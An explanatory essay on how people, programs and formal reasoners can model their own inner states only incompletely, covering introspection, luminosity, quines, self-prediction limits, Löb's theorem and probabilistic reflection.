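# Lossy self-models: how a system can know its own inner states incompletely and still use what it knows

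## What a self-model is, and what it means for one to lose information

A self-model is a system's internal representation of its own states, dispositions or reasoning. The system may be a person, an animal, a computer program or a neural network. Psychologists use the idea to explain how people control their limbs and judge their own memories, and philosophers use it in arguments about how far anyone can know their own mind. More recently, researchers have asked whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, have anything similar. A self-model is usually much simpler than the system it describes. It can leave things out, or get some of them wrong, and still be useful to the system and to others who rely on the system's reports. How useful it is depends on what is missing and what the model is for.

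*Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (Mazor, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who wants a durian, a fruit with a very strong smell. She smells nothing in the fruit aisle and starts to conclude that the shop has none, but then wonders whether something is wrong with her nose. She sniffs a mandarin and can smell it. Now she is confident that there are no durians, because she has learned that her nose works, even though she has learned nothing new about the shop's stock.

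An inner state is any state of a system that an outside observer does not see directly, such as a belief, a pattern of activations in a network, or the condition of her sense of smell. Her expectation that she would smell a durian if one were near is part of her self-model. She has access to an inner state if she can use information about it in reasoning, control or report. Here she uses such information to reason from "I smell nothing" to "there is nothing here to smell". If she tells a friend that she smells nothing, she makes an introspective report, a statement about her own inner state. Philosophers often require more than this for introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) requires at least that the process yield judgements about a mind, about one's own mind only, and about what is going on in it now or was a moment ago. Many philosophers add that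 the process must be direct, which would rule out sniffing a mandarin, and that it must detect a state that was already there.

Access does not require words. Mazor knows that there is no glass of water on his desk, and if a friend asked how, he would probably answer that he could see it was not there. In fact he failed to see a glass and took it for granted that he would have seen one. The second half is a belief about his own perception, and he uses it without thinking to mention it. He takes self-models in general to be like this: often impossible to report, able to generate predictions about situations the owner has never met, and simplified, because a model has to trade exactitude against ease of use. (Even a program that contains its own full text runs into limits on what it can work out about itself.)

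### Omission, noise, bias and invention

A self-model can fall short in four ways, and the body provides examples of most of them. The brain keeps a running model of the body's configuration, called the body schema. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, describe this model as simplified and therefore sometimes inaccurate. When someone reaches for a cup, the motor system sets muscle forces based on the arm's position in the schema.

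Omission, or coarse-graining, is the most common way a self-model falls short, and often the most harmless. The body schema presumably has no entry for single muscle fibres, and it represents many different muscle states as the same posture. Graziano and Webb suggest that the brain keeps a similarly simplified model of its own attention. A model of this kind is lossy in the strict sense because it maps different inner states to the same representation, so nobody can fully recover the original state from that representation.

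With random noise, the same state produces different representations on different occasions. This also loses information, because any one representation could have come from several states. Graziano and Webb's closest example is a numb arm that its owner cannot see, so the schema becomes less specific. The owner then has trouble moving the arm accurately or even holding it still, and sometimes overshoots.

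Bias is a steady error in one direction. If the schema misplaces the arm, the motor system sets forces for the wrong starting point and the hand misses. But a model can be biased without being lossy. If the schema always put the arm five centimetres too far to the left, each true position would still have its own reading, and anyone who knew about the error could subtract it, though the owner usually doesn't know.

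Invention is the worst of the four because the representation does not depend on the state at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which shoppers explained why they had chosen a pair of stockings. The position of the stockings had influenced their choice, but they denied this when the researchers suggested it. Their explanations resembled the guesses that outside observers made about them. Psychologists call a sincere but false account produced without the relevant information a confabulation. It lacks grounding, which is the causal dependence of a report on the state it describes. If a report is grounded, it would have been different had the state been different. An invented account can still be true by luck, so a single correct report is weak evidence of grounding.

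### Luminosity, and the argument against it

On an old view, the mind knows some of its own states without losing any information. Descartes held that the mind is aware of everything in it, and De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, finds the same idea in philosophy today. In the modern version, a condition is "luminous" if whoever is in it is in a position to know that they are in it. A person is in a position to know something if they will know it once they have done what they can to settle the question. Being in pain and feeling cold seem to be good candidates for luminous conditions.

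The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson (1996) argued that no condition is luminous, trivial ones aside, and he developed the argument in his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets it out as follows. A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so that if she is in a position to know it, she does know it. Her powers of discrimination are limited, and she notices no change from one millisecond to the next. Number the milliseconds from 0 at dawn to *n* at noon. Four claims then conflict:

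1. If she feels cold at moment *i*, she knows at moment *i* that she feels cold.
2. If she knows at moment *i* that she feels cold, she does feel cold at moment *i* + 1.
3. She feels cold at moment 0.
4. She does not feel cold at moment *n*.

She feels cold at dawn (claim 3), so she knows that she feels cold (claim 1), so she still feels cold a millisecond later (claim 2). Repeating the last two steps about twenty million times implies that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts claim 4. Claims 3 and 4 just describe the story, so either claim 1 or claim 2 must be false. Williamson rejects claim 1, which is luminosity.

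He keeps claim 2 because he thinks knowledge has to be safe from error. Suppose a man looks out of his window and correctly believes that it is raining, but a prankster has put up a screen outside that shows a film of rain. The man doesn't know that it is raining, because he would have believed it even if the rain had stopped. A belief that one feels cold, held a millisecond before the feeling ends, seems unsafe in much the same way.

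Critics attack this step because safety rules out only false belief in similar cases, while claim 2 makes the stronger demand that the feeling itself persist. Berker, in *Luminosity Regained*, objects that the argument works only if feeling cold and believing that one feels cold can occur without each other. If one partly constitutes the other, the woman's belief might end exactly when her feeling does, and she would never believe anything false. Srinivasan answers that what the woman would believe in similar cases also counts. Human dispositions to believe are not so finely tuned, and there is a very similar possible morning on which she feels exactly the same but goes on believing that she feels cold for a moment after the feeling ends. This is an empirical claim about people, and it could be false of some other kind of creature. For readers who insist that the feeling and the belief cannot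 occur separately, she offers a second defence based on confidence, which fades gradually, whereas outright belief may end abruptly.

I find no consensus to report on beliefs about one's own beliefs.

 

De Rizzo argues that if degrees of confidence make up a belief, one can again defend a constitutive link between having a belief and believing that one has it, and the argument against luminosity is inconclusive in that case. Reed, in *Shelter for the cognitively homeless*, instead defines a weaker kind of luminosity that Williamson's reasoning does not apply to.

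Even if the argument succeeds, it shows a failure of knowledge only near the border between feeling cold and not feeling cold. The woman can still know at dawn that she is freezing. In a passage assigned for discussion in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, Williamson grants that much is in fact accessible to our knowledge, but he denies that it is inherently accessible. A system with a limited ability to distinguish states will represent neighbouring states the same way, so near a border it will sometimes be in a state without being able to tell.

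### Metzinger's transparency

*Précis* (Metzinger, 2005), a summary of Metzinger's book *Being No One*, uses "transparency" in a different sense. There, a conscious representation is transparent when its owner cannot attend to the earlier stages of processing that produced it. The owner looks through it and notices only what it depicts. Someone holding a sheet of paper, for example, experiences the paper but not the brain process that represents it. A transparent self-model is therefore one that its user cannot recognise as a model. Metzinger thinks this explains why people experience themselves as being someone. He also makes the much bolder claim that no selves exist.

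Transparency in Metzinger's sense comes in degrees. Sensory experience is usually fully transparent, conscious thought is mostly opaque because people can generally tell that they are thinking, and emotions lie in between. He explicitly distinguishes transparency from the Cartesian idea that people cannot be wrong about the contents of their own consciousness, so a self-model can be transparent in his sense and still be badly mistaken. In the more ordinary sense, transparency is how well a system can see its own inner states. A self-model that is transparent in Metzinger's sense has little of this ordinary transparency, because its owner cannot see how it came about.

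Metzinger sees an advantage in this blindness, because a creature with little time and few neurons saves computation by not tracking how its own representations arise. Opacity is useful too, because it lets the creature take into account that a representation may be false. Limanowski and Friston (2018), in *‘Seeing the Dark’*, propose that opacity is related to how precise the brain expects its information to be. This is a hypothesis about mechanism, but it fits the practical point that a creature has no reason to correct a reduced model if it takes that model for the real thing.

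### Counting what remains

Information theory measures loss in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so identifying one of eight equally likely states takes three bits. When some states are more likely than others, fewer bits are needed on average. *Synergy Makes Direct Perception Inefficient* gives the example of a source with four states, whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and calculates that it needs an average of 1.76 bits per message. This number is the source's entropy, the limit of compression without loss. If fewer bits are available, some different messages must share the same signal.

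Rate–distortion theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon, deals with that situation. *An Information-Theoretic Account of Semantic Interference in Word Production* explains it with a picture of a zebra that the sender cannot transmit perfectly. The rate is the amount of information the sender can get across, and the distortion measures how far the received picture differs from the original. In symbols, with *X* for the original and *Y* for what the receiver reconstructs,

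*R*(*D*) = min *I*(*X*; *Y*), subject to E[*d*(*X*, *Y*)] ≤ *D*.

Here *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the number of bits that *Y* carries about *X*, and *d* is the penalty for reconstructing *X* as *Y*. The formula gives the fewest bits needed to keep the average penalty at or below *D*.

The theory leaves the choice of *d* open, and for self-models nearly everything depends on that choice. *Y* can also be something other than a picture. *Balancing the Encoder and Decoder Complexity in Image Compression for Classification* notes that in compression for machines it is often a prediction target, so a program that only has to name the animal in a picture can discard most of the picture's detail. The paper on word production goes further and defines the distortion as the penalty for the resulting action. For a self-model, *X* is the inner state, *Y* is what the system does or reports based on the model, and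 *d* is how much worse it does by relying on the model instead of the state itself.

### An agent that may abstain

In a constructed example, an agent faces a long series of questions. Its chance *p* of answering each one correctly is equally likely to be any of eight values: 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and so on up to 15/16. It gains 1 point for a correct answer, loses 1 for a wrong answer, and gets 0 if it abstains. Answering therefore earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. The inner state is *p*, and the self-model is whatever reading of *p* the agent has.

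With full self-knowledge (three bits), the agent answers at the four highest values, earning 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, and abstains at the other four, earning nothing. Its average over all eight is 0.25. If the reading is reduced to a single bit, "above one half" or "below one half", the agent answers the same questions and still earns 0.25. With no self-knowledge it earns 0, whether it always answers or always abstains. If the single bit is wrong 10% of the time, the agent misses a tenth of its gains and answers a tenth of the questions it should have left alone, so its average falls to 0.20.

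Now suppose the penalty for an error rises from 1 to 3. Answering then has an expected score of 4*p* − 3, which is positive only when *p* is above three quarters. An agent with full self-knowledge averages 0.125. An agent that still answers whenever its one bit indicates that *p* is above one half averages 0, because its losses at 9/16 and 11/16 cancel its gains at 13/16 and 15/16. The bit is as accurate as before, but the agent now needs to know whether *p* is above three quarters.

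The table adds a few other readings. In each row the agent takes its reading at face value.

| Reading of *p* | Bits about *p* | Average gain, error costs 1 | Average gain, error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Which quarter of the scale | 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Above or below 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Above or below 3/4 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.125 |
| Above or below 1/2, wrong 10% of the time | 0.53 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
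| One step too high (the top value stays put) | 2.75 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| "Above" or "below" 1/2 by coin toss | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| None; the agent abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The biased reading, which is one step too high, keeps almost all the information but scores lower at the first stakes than the single accurate bit. An agent that knew about the bias could correct for it and lose nothing in either column. A reading invented by coin toss can't be corrected. It is worthless when the penalty for errors is small, and when the penalty is large it does worse than no self-model, because an agent without one can abstain. Two bits are enough for both sets of stakes, though a third set could require the third bit.

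The usefulness of a self-model therefore depends on the decision it serves, and a count of bits cannot determine it. Four questions apply to any self-model. The first is what it models, which may be a chance of success, as here, a program's own text, or a habit of choosing. The second is what it loses, and whether through omission, noise, bias or invention. The third is what the remaining information is good for, given what its owner or the people who rely on its reports have to decide. The fourth is how anyone can check it. In the example *p* is known by construction, but an outsider normally has to infer an inner state from behaviour, from a long record of reports and outcomes, or from an experiment that changes the state and tests whether the report changes with it.

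## Programs that contain their own description

A computer program can hold a complete description of itself, down to the last character, and use it in any calculation. Programs are therefore a counterexample to the argument that every self-model must be lossy because a complete one would have to include the model itself, then the model of the model, and so on without end. A program still cannot predict everything it will do, however, and no part of a machine can read the machine's whole current state.

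### A program that prints its own text

A quine, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, is a program that prints its own text without reading it from a file. A program can't do this just by quoting its whole text in a print command. In the programming language Python, the command `print('hello')` prints the word "hello". Replacing "hello" with the whole command would make the command longer too. It always has nine more characters than the text it prints (the word "print", two brackets and two quotation marks), so it can never print all of itself.

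The solution is to store a text with a gap in it and then fill the gap with the text itself:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores text under the name `s`. In that text, `%r` marks a gap and puts quotation marks around whatever fills it, `\n` stands for a line break, and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap in `s` with `s` itself and prints the result. The first line of the output is `s = ` followed by the whole stored text in quotation marks, and the second is `print(s % s)`, so the output matches the program character for character.

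The regress stops because the program uses the stored text in two ways, as instructions and as data. In `s % s`, the left `s` is a pattern for Python to follow, and the right `s` is a string to copy. The stored text needs only a two-character mark where the copy will go, not a copy of itself. The trick also works in English. Anyone who follows the instruction *Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* writes out that same instruction.

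A program can do more with its own text than print it. If `print(s % s)` becomes `print(len(s % s))`, with the same change in the stored text, the program prints 50, the number of characters in its two lines, including the line break.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general result behind this, the recursion theorem. Number all possible programs, and write *φ*(*i*) for the function that program number *i* computes. Let *f* be any computable rule that turns every program number into a program number. Then there is a program *n* such that

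*φ*(*f*(*n*)) = *φ*(*n*).

Any mechanical rule for rewriting programs leaves at least one program computing the same function as before. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, uses this theorem to derive a program that describes itself. He takes the rule that replaces program number *y* with a program that ignores its input and outputs *y*. By the theorem, some program *n* computes the same function as its replacement, which outputs *n*. Program *n* therefore outputs its own number, which encodes its full text. If the rule instead replaces program *y* with one that performs some other calculation on *y*, the same reasoning yields a program that performs that calculation on its own text.

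### Supplied and inspected descriptions

A quine's complete self-description comes from its programmer, not from self-examination. Calude, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, trace this distinction to the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied machines that reproduce themselves. A finite system can hold a "passive" description of itself from an outside agent and use it to simulate itself, but in general it cannot get such a description "actively", by self-inspection. One reason is that no general method recovers the rule a machine follows from a record of its behaviour. Another is that examining a machine can change its state, so answering one question by experiment may make it impossible to answer another.

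If someone adds a comment, which Python ignores, to the end of the quine's second line, the program still prints the old text, so its self-description is now wrong. The original output was accurate because the programmer had matched the stored text to the rest of the program. It was not fully grounded, since part of the program could change without changing the report. A program that read and printed its own file would show the comment, but only because the operating system keeps the text where the program can find it.

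### Forecasts that the program can read

A program that has its full text may still be unable to work out everything it will do. The logician Kurt Gödel considered the human version of this problem, according to notes that Calude and colleagues quote. He thought a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible, but that a "mischievous person" who learned the theory could act to negate it. He concluded that such a theory exists and that no mischievous person will ever learn it.

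The mischievous person is easy to write as a program. Take any forecaster that reads the text of a program and outputs, by a fixed deadline, either 0 or 1 as its forecast of what that program will output. Then build a program that does three things:

1. It obtains its own text, which Kleene's theorem makes possible.
2. It runs the forecaster on that text.
3. It outputs 1 if the forecast is 0, and 0 if the forecast is 1.

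This program does the opposite of whatever the forecaster predicts, so the forecaster is always wrong about it. The program is still deterministic, and another forecaster with a little more time could predict it correctly by running the first forecaster and flipping its answer. But a programmer could then write a new program that consults the second forecaster and does the opposite, so no forecaster is right about every program that can consult it.

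The physicist Roger Penrose argued that if the laws of the universe fixed everything and were computable, a person could calculate their next action and then do something else, which would be a contradiction. He suggested that the laws might therefore not be computable, though he admitted he was uneasy about this. The contrary program follows computable rules and does the opposite of its forecast, and the only consequence is that the forecast is wrong, so there seems to be no need to suppose that the laws are not computable.

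This argument depends on the program doing the opposite of its forecast. If the program instead reads its forecast and copies it, every forecast comes true. Gödel saw no conflict between free will and complete foreknowledge of one's own actions, because people do not deliberately do the opposite of what they want.

Self-prediction can also fail without any contrariness, because it takes too long. Calude and colleagues suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that a computer able to run any program could also predict the result of any computation faster than the computation itself. Choose a result and the fastest program that produces it on that computer. The predictor runs on the same computer and would deliver the result sooner, so the chosen program was not the fastest after all. For some of its own computations, then, the computer has no quicker way to learn the result than to carry them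 out. Svozil adds that a complete self-description is "no entitlement to omniscience", because no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. (Löb's theorem sets a related limit on what a formal reasoner can prove about its own proofs.)

David Wolpert, who works on the physics of computation, extended the argument to physical devices in general. He defines an inference device, roughly, as anything that can be set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the world. Such a device cannot correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" A "yes" is wrong because the device did not answer "no", and a "no" is wrong because it did.

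Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, propose a laboratory experiment based on Wolpert's limit. A single photon enters an interferometer, which splits the photon's path in two and joins the halves again, and one of two detectors then clicks. In the ideal case, a setting on one of the paths determines which detector clicks. A controller runs the forecaster on a full description of the experiment to get its prediction, then changes the setting so that the other detector clicks. The photon has to stay in flight long enough for the controller to finish. The logic doesn't require quantum mechanics, since an ordinary computer could produce the same contradiction.

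Wani and colleagues argue that a forecaster gains nothing by tossing a coin, because the controller acts on the actual result of the toss. This is true of the forecast the controller reads, but a separate copy of the forecaster that tosses its own coin outside the experiment could be right up to half the time.

The failure occurs only if the forecaster can read the experiment's description and its forecast can change a setting that affects the outcome of the same run. Engineers can prevent this, for instance by keeping the description in a separate memory. Wani and colleagues call such a design "Gödel-safe". The controller can still respond to its sensors, log its forecasts, or use them to set up later runs, but it can no longer adjust a run based on an analysis of that run's own program. They also stress that their result concerns the worst case, so a forecaster that must fail on the one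 experiment built to defeat it may still be accurate on nearly everything else.

### Reading off the whole current state

A running machine has a state as well as a program text, and the state includes everything in its memory. Suppose a machine has 12 bits of memory and uses 10 of them to record its own state. The machine has 2¹² = 4,096 possible states, but the record has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible values. Each value is compatible with four states, one for each setting of the two bits outside the record. Compression cannot help, because any code still has to fit 4,096 states into 1,024 values.

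The machine can have a correct and complete record of its state if it copies the two outside bits into two bits of the record, overwriting whatever was there, but only if something other than the record guarantees that the outside bits match their copies. When they match, the record determines the whole state. Only 1,024 of the 4,096 states have this match. In each of the other 3,072, the record is identical to the record in one of the matching states, so the machine can't tell from the record whether the copying worked.

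Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved a more general theorem: an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or at random. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relational quantum mechanics, Breuer considers what an observer can infer about the whole system from the observer's own state after a measurement. He represents this inference as a map from sets of observer states to the sets of whole-system states compatible with them, and shows that no such map distinguishes all states of the whole system.

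*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) outlines the argument in two steps. First, if two states of the whole system leave the observer in the same state, the observer cannot tell them apart. Second, at least one such pair exists in any nontrivial case. The argument assumes that what the observer can infer at a given moment depends on its own state at that moment, and that something in the rest of the system can vary while the observer stays the same. Neither step involves counting states, so the argument also covers systems with infinitely many states, where a part can have as many states as the whole.

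Breuer's theorem implies that a quantum observer cannot measure all the correlations between itself and another system. According to the encyclopedia, a second apparatus can measure them if it observes both from outside. For these correlations, the outsider's advantage is the reverse of what philosophers call privileged access, in which a system has a better route to its own inner states than any comparable route open to an outsider.

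### What the limits leave open

An observer that cannot know a system's complete state may still know part of it exactly. Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2024), in *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws*, construct a simple deterministic physics in which observers are physical systems like any other. An observer's knowledge rests on its own position, like that of a needle on a dial, and the observer has no direct access to its own momentum. Fankhauser and colleagues prove that such an observer can never learn the complete state of another system. It can learn a particle's position or its momentum, but not both at once. In general, if 2*n* numbers describe a system, the observer can learn at most *n* independent quantities, with some choice about which ones.

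Other proofs depend on a demanding standard. In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts (2018) argues that no observer can perfectly observe its own state, but "perfect" observation of a property requires the right answer in every state in which the observed system has that property. An observer who is right in nearly every such state fails this test. Svozil's limit on self-inspection assumes that every measurement changes the result it is meant to record. He grants that in classical physics one could in principle make the disturbance arbitrarily small, which would remove the limit for all practical purposes. Quantum mechanics does not allow this, because a measurement has to exchange at least one quantum.

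These results rule out self-knowledge that is exact and covers every case, but a self-model can be useful without being either. The agent that could abstain from answering needed only one bit about its own chance of success, which fits easily in a ten-bit record. Contrary programs are also specially constructed, whereas someone who predicts what they will eat for breakfast does not usually try to prove the prediction wrong. Experiments are needed to find out how often people or language models predict their own behaviour correctly.

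The theorems also do not explain why people and neural networks sometimes introspect so poorly. The shoppers who denied that the position of the stockings had influenced their choice were missing very little information, which a brain could easily store. The counting argument shows that any record of the whole must lose something, but it does not determine what. It applies equally to systems that introspect well and systems that introspect badly, so it cannot explain the difference between them. More likely, the relevant information never reached the part of the brain that produced the shoppers' answer, or the shoppers had never had much reason to get such answers right.

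## A reasoner that assigns probabilities to its own beliefs

A program can have access to all of its own code and still be unable to show that its conclusions are always true. Suppose a reasoner believes only what it can prove from fixed axioms, such as those of arithmetic. It can reason about its own proofs, because logicians can encode statements about proofs as statements about numbers. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that such a reasoner cannot believe in general that whatever it proves is true and remain consistent. A reasoner that works with probabilities can come much closer to trusting its own conclusions, provided it gives up exact knowledge of those probabilities.

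### Löb's theorem

Write □*A* for "*A* is provable from the reasoner's axioms". Löb's theorem is that if the reasoner can prove □*φ* → *φ* ("if *φ* is provable, then *φ*"), it can prove *φ*. The derivation needs three facts about provability:

- Necessitation: if the reasoner proves *A*, it can also prove □*A*.
- Distribution: it can prove □(*A* → *B*) → (□*A* → □*B*).
- Positive introspection: it can prove □*A* → □□*A*.

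It also needs a sentence *ψ* that is equivalent to "if *ψ* is provable, then *φ*". Arithmetic contains such sentences for much the same reason that a program can contain its own text. Now suppose the reasoner has proved □*φ* → *φ*. It can continue as follows:

1. *ψ* ↔ (□*ψ* → *φ*), by the choice of *ψ*.
2. □*ψ* → □(□*ψ* → *φ*), from 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □*ψ* → (□□*ψ* → □*φ*), from 2 by distribution.
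4. □*ψ* → □□*ψ*, by positive introspection.
5. □*ψ* → □*φ*, from 3 and 4.
6. □*ψ* → *φ*, from 5 and the assumption that □*φ* → *φ*.
7. *ψ*, from 6 and 1.
8. □*ψ*, from 7 by necessitation.
9. *φ*, from 6 and 8.

If *φ* is "0 = 1", then □*φ* → *φ* means "I never prove that 0 = 1". A reasoner that could prove this about itself could also prove that 0 = 1, so no consistent reasoner of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If *φ* is an open conjecture, the reasoner cannot assert "if I prove it, it is true" until it has proved the conjecture, when the assertion is no longer useful. All its theorems may be true, and its description of its own rules may be complete, but it cannot conclude that the rules are sound in general.

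Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) describes work by Andrew Critch on programs that play this game after reading each other's code. Suppose the players are two copies of a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and let *φ* be "both cooperate". If *φ* is provable, both copies find a proof and cooperate, so □*φ* → *φ* follows from the code alone. By Löb's theorem, *φ* is then provable, so they cooperate. Critch proved a version of the theorem for programs that can search only proofs of limited length.

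### Relying on a proof that someone else has checked

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that may perform a certain action only after it has verified a sentence *A*. The machine builds an assistant that reasons from the same axioms, and the assistant reports that it has proved *A*. The machine can conclude that *A* is provable, but not that *A* is true. To act, it must check the assistant's proof line by line, although it already knows the proof will pass.

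The same thing can happen without an assistant. The machine may have a short proof that a proof of *A* exists, while the proof of *A* itself is too long to write out. Anything that plans ahead is often in this position, since it has to count on conclusions it has not yet reached. It needs self-trust, meaning reliance on its own present or future judgements as a guide to what is true.

Weaver shows that it is not enough to let the machine act on "*A* is provable" as well as on *A*. The machine might prove "either *A* is true or *A* is provable" without being able to prove either half. Each half alone would allow the action, but the combined sentence does not. The rule also fails for general statements. Let *A*(*n*) be "*n* is not the code number of a proof that 0 = 1". The machine can prove that every instance of *A*(*n*) is provable. Either *n* is not such a code, which a finite check confirms,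 or it is, in which case the axioms are inconsistent and prove everything. But *A*(*n*) holds for all *n* exactly when the machine's own axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove.

### Two repairs within logic

Weaver adds a predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. The machine may always infer "*A* is assertible" from *A*, but it has no general rule for inferring *A* from "*A* is assertible". In the resulting system, the machine can prove that every theorem of that same system is assertible. Weaver then adds a rule that whenever *A* licenses an action, "*A* is assertible" licenses it too. With this rule, the machine can act on its assistant's report. The rule also handles the two cases that defeated the patch.

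The machine still never concludes that *A* is true. Its designers have written that last step into the conditions for acting. The machine must also use intuitionistic logic for the new predicate, so it cannot assume that a sentence either is assertible or isn't. The guarantee also depends on the original axioms. If they consist of ordinary arithmetic plus the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent, the system proves that "0 = 1" is assertible.

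Weaver finds it much harder to justify a successor that acts on its own, because the first machine must approve all the successor's decisions in advance. In his construction, each machine must prove that its goal is assertibly assertibly … assertibly achieved, and each successor's standard has one "assertibly" fewer. A countdown from an ordinary whole number must end, so he starts from a nonstandard number, which allows the countdown to go on forever. He suggests thinking of the starting number as some unspecified, very large number, and he doubts that the problem as posed has a standard solution.

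Ahrenbach instead gives up positive introspection, the principle that whoever knows something knows that they know it. The logics that philosophers and game theorists most often use for knowledge and belief include or imply this principle, and they also assume that knowledge is true or that beliefs are consistent. These assumptions lead to a contradiction, by Löb's theorem, once a reasoner can form self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach proposes two replacement logics for agents that do not always know what they know. Giving up positive introspection may not be a great loss, since it fails anyway if Williamson is right that no interesting condition is luminous.

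However, the replacement logics assume that whatever the agent knows is true and that it knows whatever it can prove, and these two assumptions lead to a contradiction. Take a sentence *λ* that is equivalent to "I do not know *λ*". If the agent knew *λ*, then *λ* would be true and the agent would not know it, so the agent does not know *λ*. But that conclusion is equivalent to *λ*, so the agent has proved *λ* and therefore knows it. This argument, a form of the paradox of the knower, does not use positive introspection. Ahrenbach proves that Löb's theorem does not follow from the listed axioms, but those axioms include no self-referential sentences. The argument does not carry over to belief, which Ahrenbach doesn't assume to be true, so the repair may still work there.

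### Probabilities of probabilities

Replacing proof with probability does not by itself remove the difficulty. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) gives a very weak theory of credences, or degrees of belief, and shows that adding the rule "if I am certain of something, I am certain that I am certain of it" makes the theory inconsistent. The proof uses a sentence equivalent to "I am not certain of this sentence". If the reasoner were certain of the sentence, the rule would make it certain that it was certain, and so certain that the sentence was false. It cannot be certain of both the sentence and its negation, so it is not certain of the sentence. But the reasoner has now proved the sentence, and it is certain of whatever it proves, which is a contradiction.

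In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a slightly weaker rule that is consistent. They worked on it at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and MIRI announced the result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). They started from the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can contain a predicate that picks out exactly its own true sentences. They showed that a language can still contain a symbol for a probability function over its own sentences.

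Let *P* assign a probability to every sentence, including sentences about *P*. The probabilities must be coherent, so that theorems get 1, contradictions get 0, and the probability of *φ* is the sum of the probabilities of "*φ* and *χ*" and "*φ* and not *χ*". Christiano and his co-authors add a reflection principle, the general name for a rule that ties what a reasoner believes to what it believes about its own beliefs. For every sentence *φ* and all rational numbers *a* and *b*,

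if *a* < *P*(*φ*) < *b*, then *P*("*a* < *P*(*φ*) < *b*") = 1.

If the reasoner's credence in rain is 0.7, the reasoner is certain that this credence lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also that it lies between 0.6999 and 0.7001.

Now take a sentence *G* that is equivalent to "my probability for *G* is below 1/2". There are three possibilities:

- *P*(*G*) is below 1/2. By the reflection principle the reasoner is certain that it is below 1/2. That makes it certain of *G*, so *P*(*G*) = 1, a contradiction.
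- *P*(*G*) is above 1/2. The reasoner is certain that it is above 1/2 and therefore certain that *G* is false, so *P*(*G*) = 0, again a contradiction.
- *P*(*G*) is exactly 1/2. The reasoner is certain that the value lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or in any other open interval around 1/2, but it is not certain that the value is 1/2.

Only the third case is possible. If the reasoner were certain of the exact value, it would be certain that *G* is false, and *P*(*G*) would be 0. It gives probability 1/2 to *G*, the claim that the value is below 1/2, so it can give the exact value a probability of at most 1/2. The self-model is therefore lossy, but the margin of uncertainty is smaller than any positive number.

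The self-model can even be wrong by such a margin. Let *H* be equivalent to "my probability for *H* is below 1". If *P*(*H*) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of this and therefore certain of *H*, which is a contradiction. So *P*(*H*) = 1, and the reasoner is certain of the false claim that *P*(*H*) is below 1. The reflection principle therefore cannot also hold in reverse. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a guide to the paper, points out that a reverse principle holds for intervals that include their endpoints. If the reasoner gives any positive probability to *a* ≤ *P*(*φ*) ≤ *b*, then *P*(*φ*) lies in that range.

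Some of Löb's problem remains, because the reasoner cannot be certain that it obeys the reflection principle in general. If it were certain of this and knew that its probabilities were coherent, it could work through the argument about *H* for itself. It would become certain that *P*(*H*) = 1, and therefore that *H* is false, while still assigning *H* probability 1.

The proof that such a *P* exists uses a fixed-point theorem. It matches each coherent assignment *Q* with the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form "*Q*(*φ*) lies between *a* and *b*". The theorem guarantees that at least one assignment belongs to its own set, and so gives probability 1 to the true statements of this form about itself. The proof doesn't show how to find such an assignment, and no algorithm can compute one or even approximate it to within a quarter. Such an algorithm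 would give high values to all sentences provable in arithmetic and low values to all refutable ones, and no algorithm can separate these two groups. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers a more demanding ideal, probability functions that treat the facts of arithmetic as fixed, and uses Tarski's theorem to show that the language of arithmetic cannot even define them.

In Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* (2015), some self-referential sentences get a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The range can be as wide as 0 to 1, which avoids the paradox but gives the reasoner no guidance about that sentence.

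### A market in mathematical statements

A reasoner that cannot compute the right probabilities could still approach them over time. In a 2009 discussion post, *self-referential probability theory*, Abram Demski suggested that a system with probabilistic self-reference might keep learning about itself instead of having to understand itself completely from the start. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) later gave an algorithm that does something similar.

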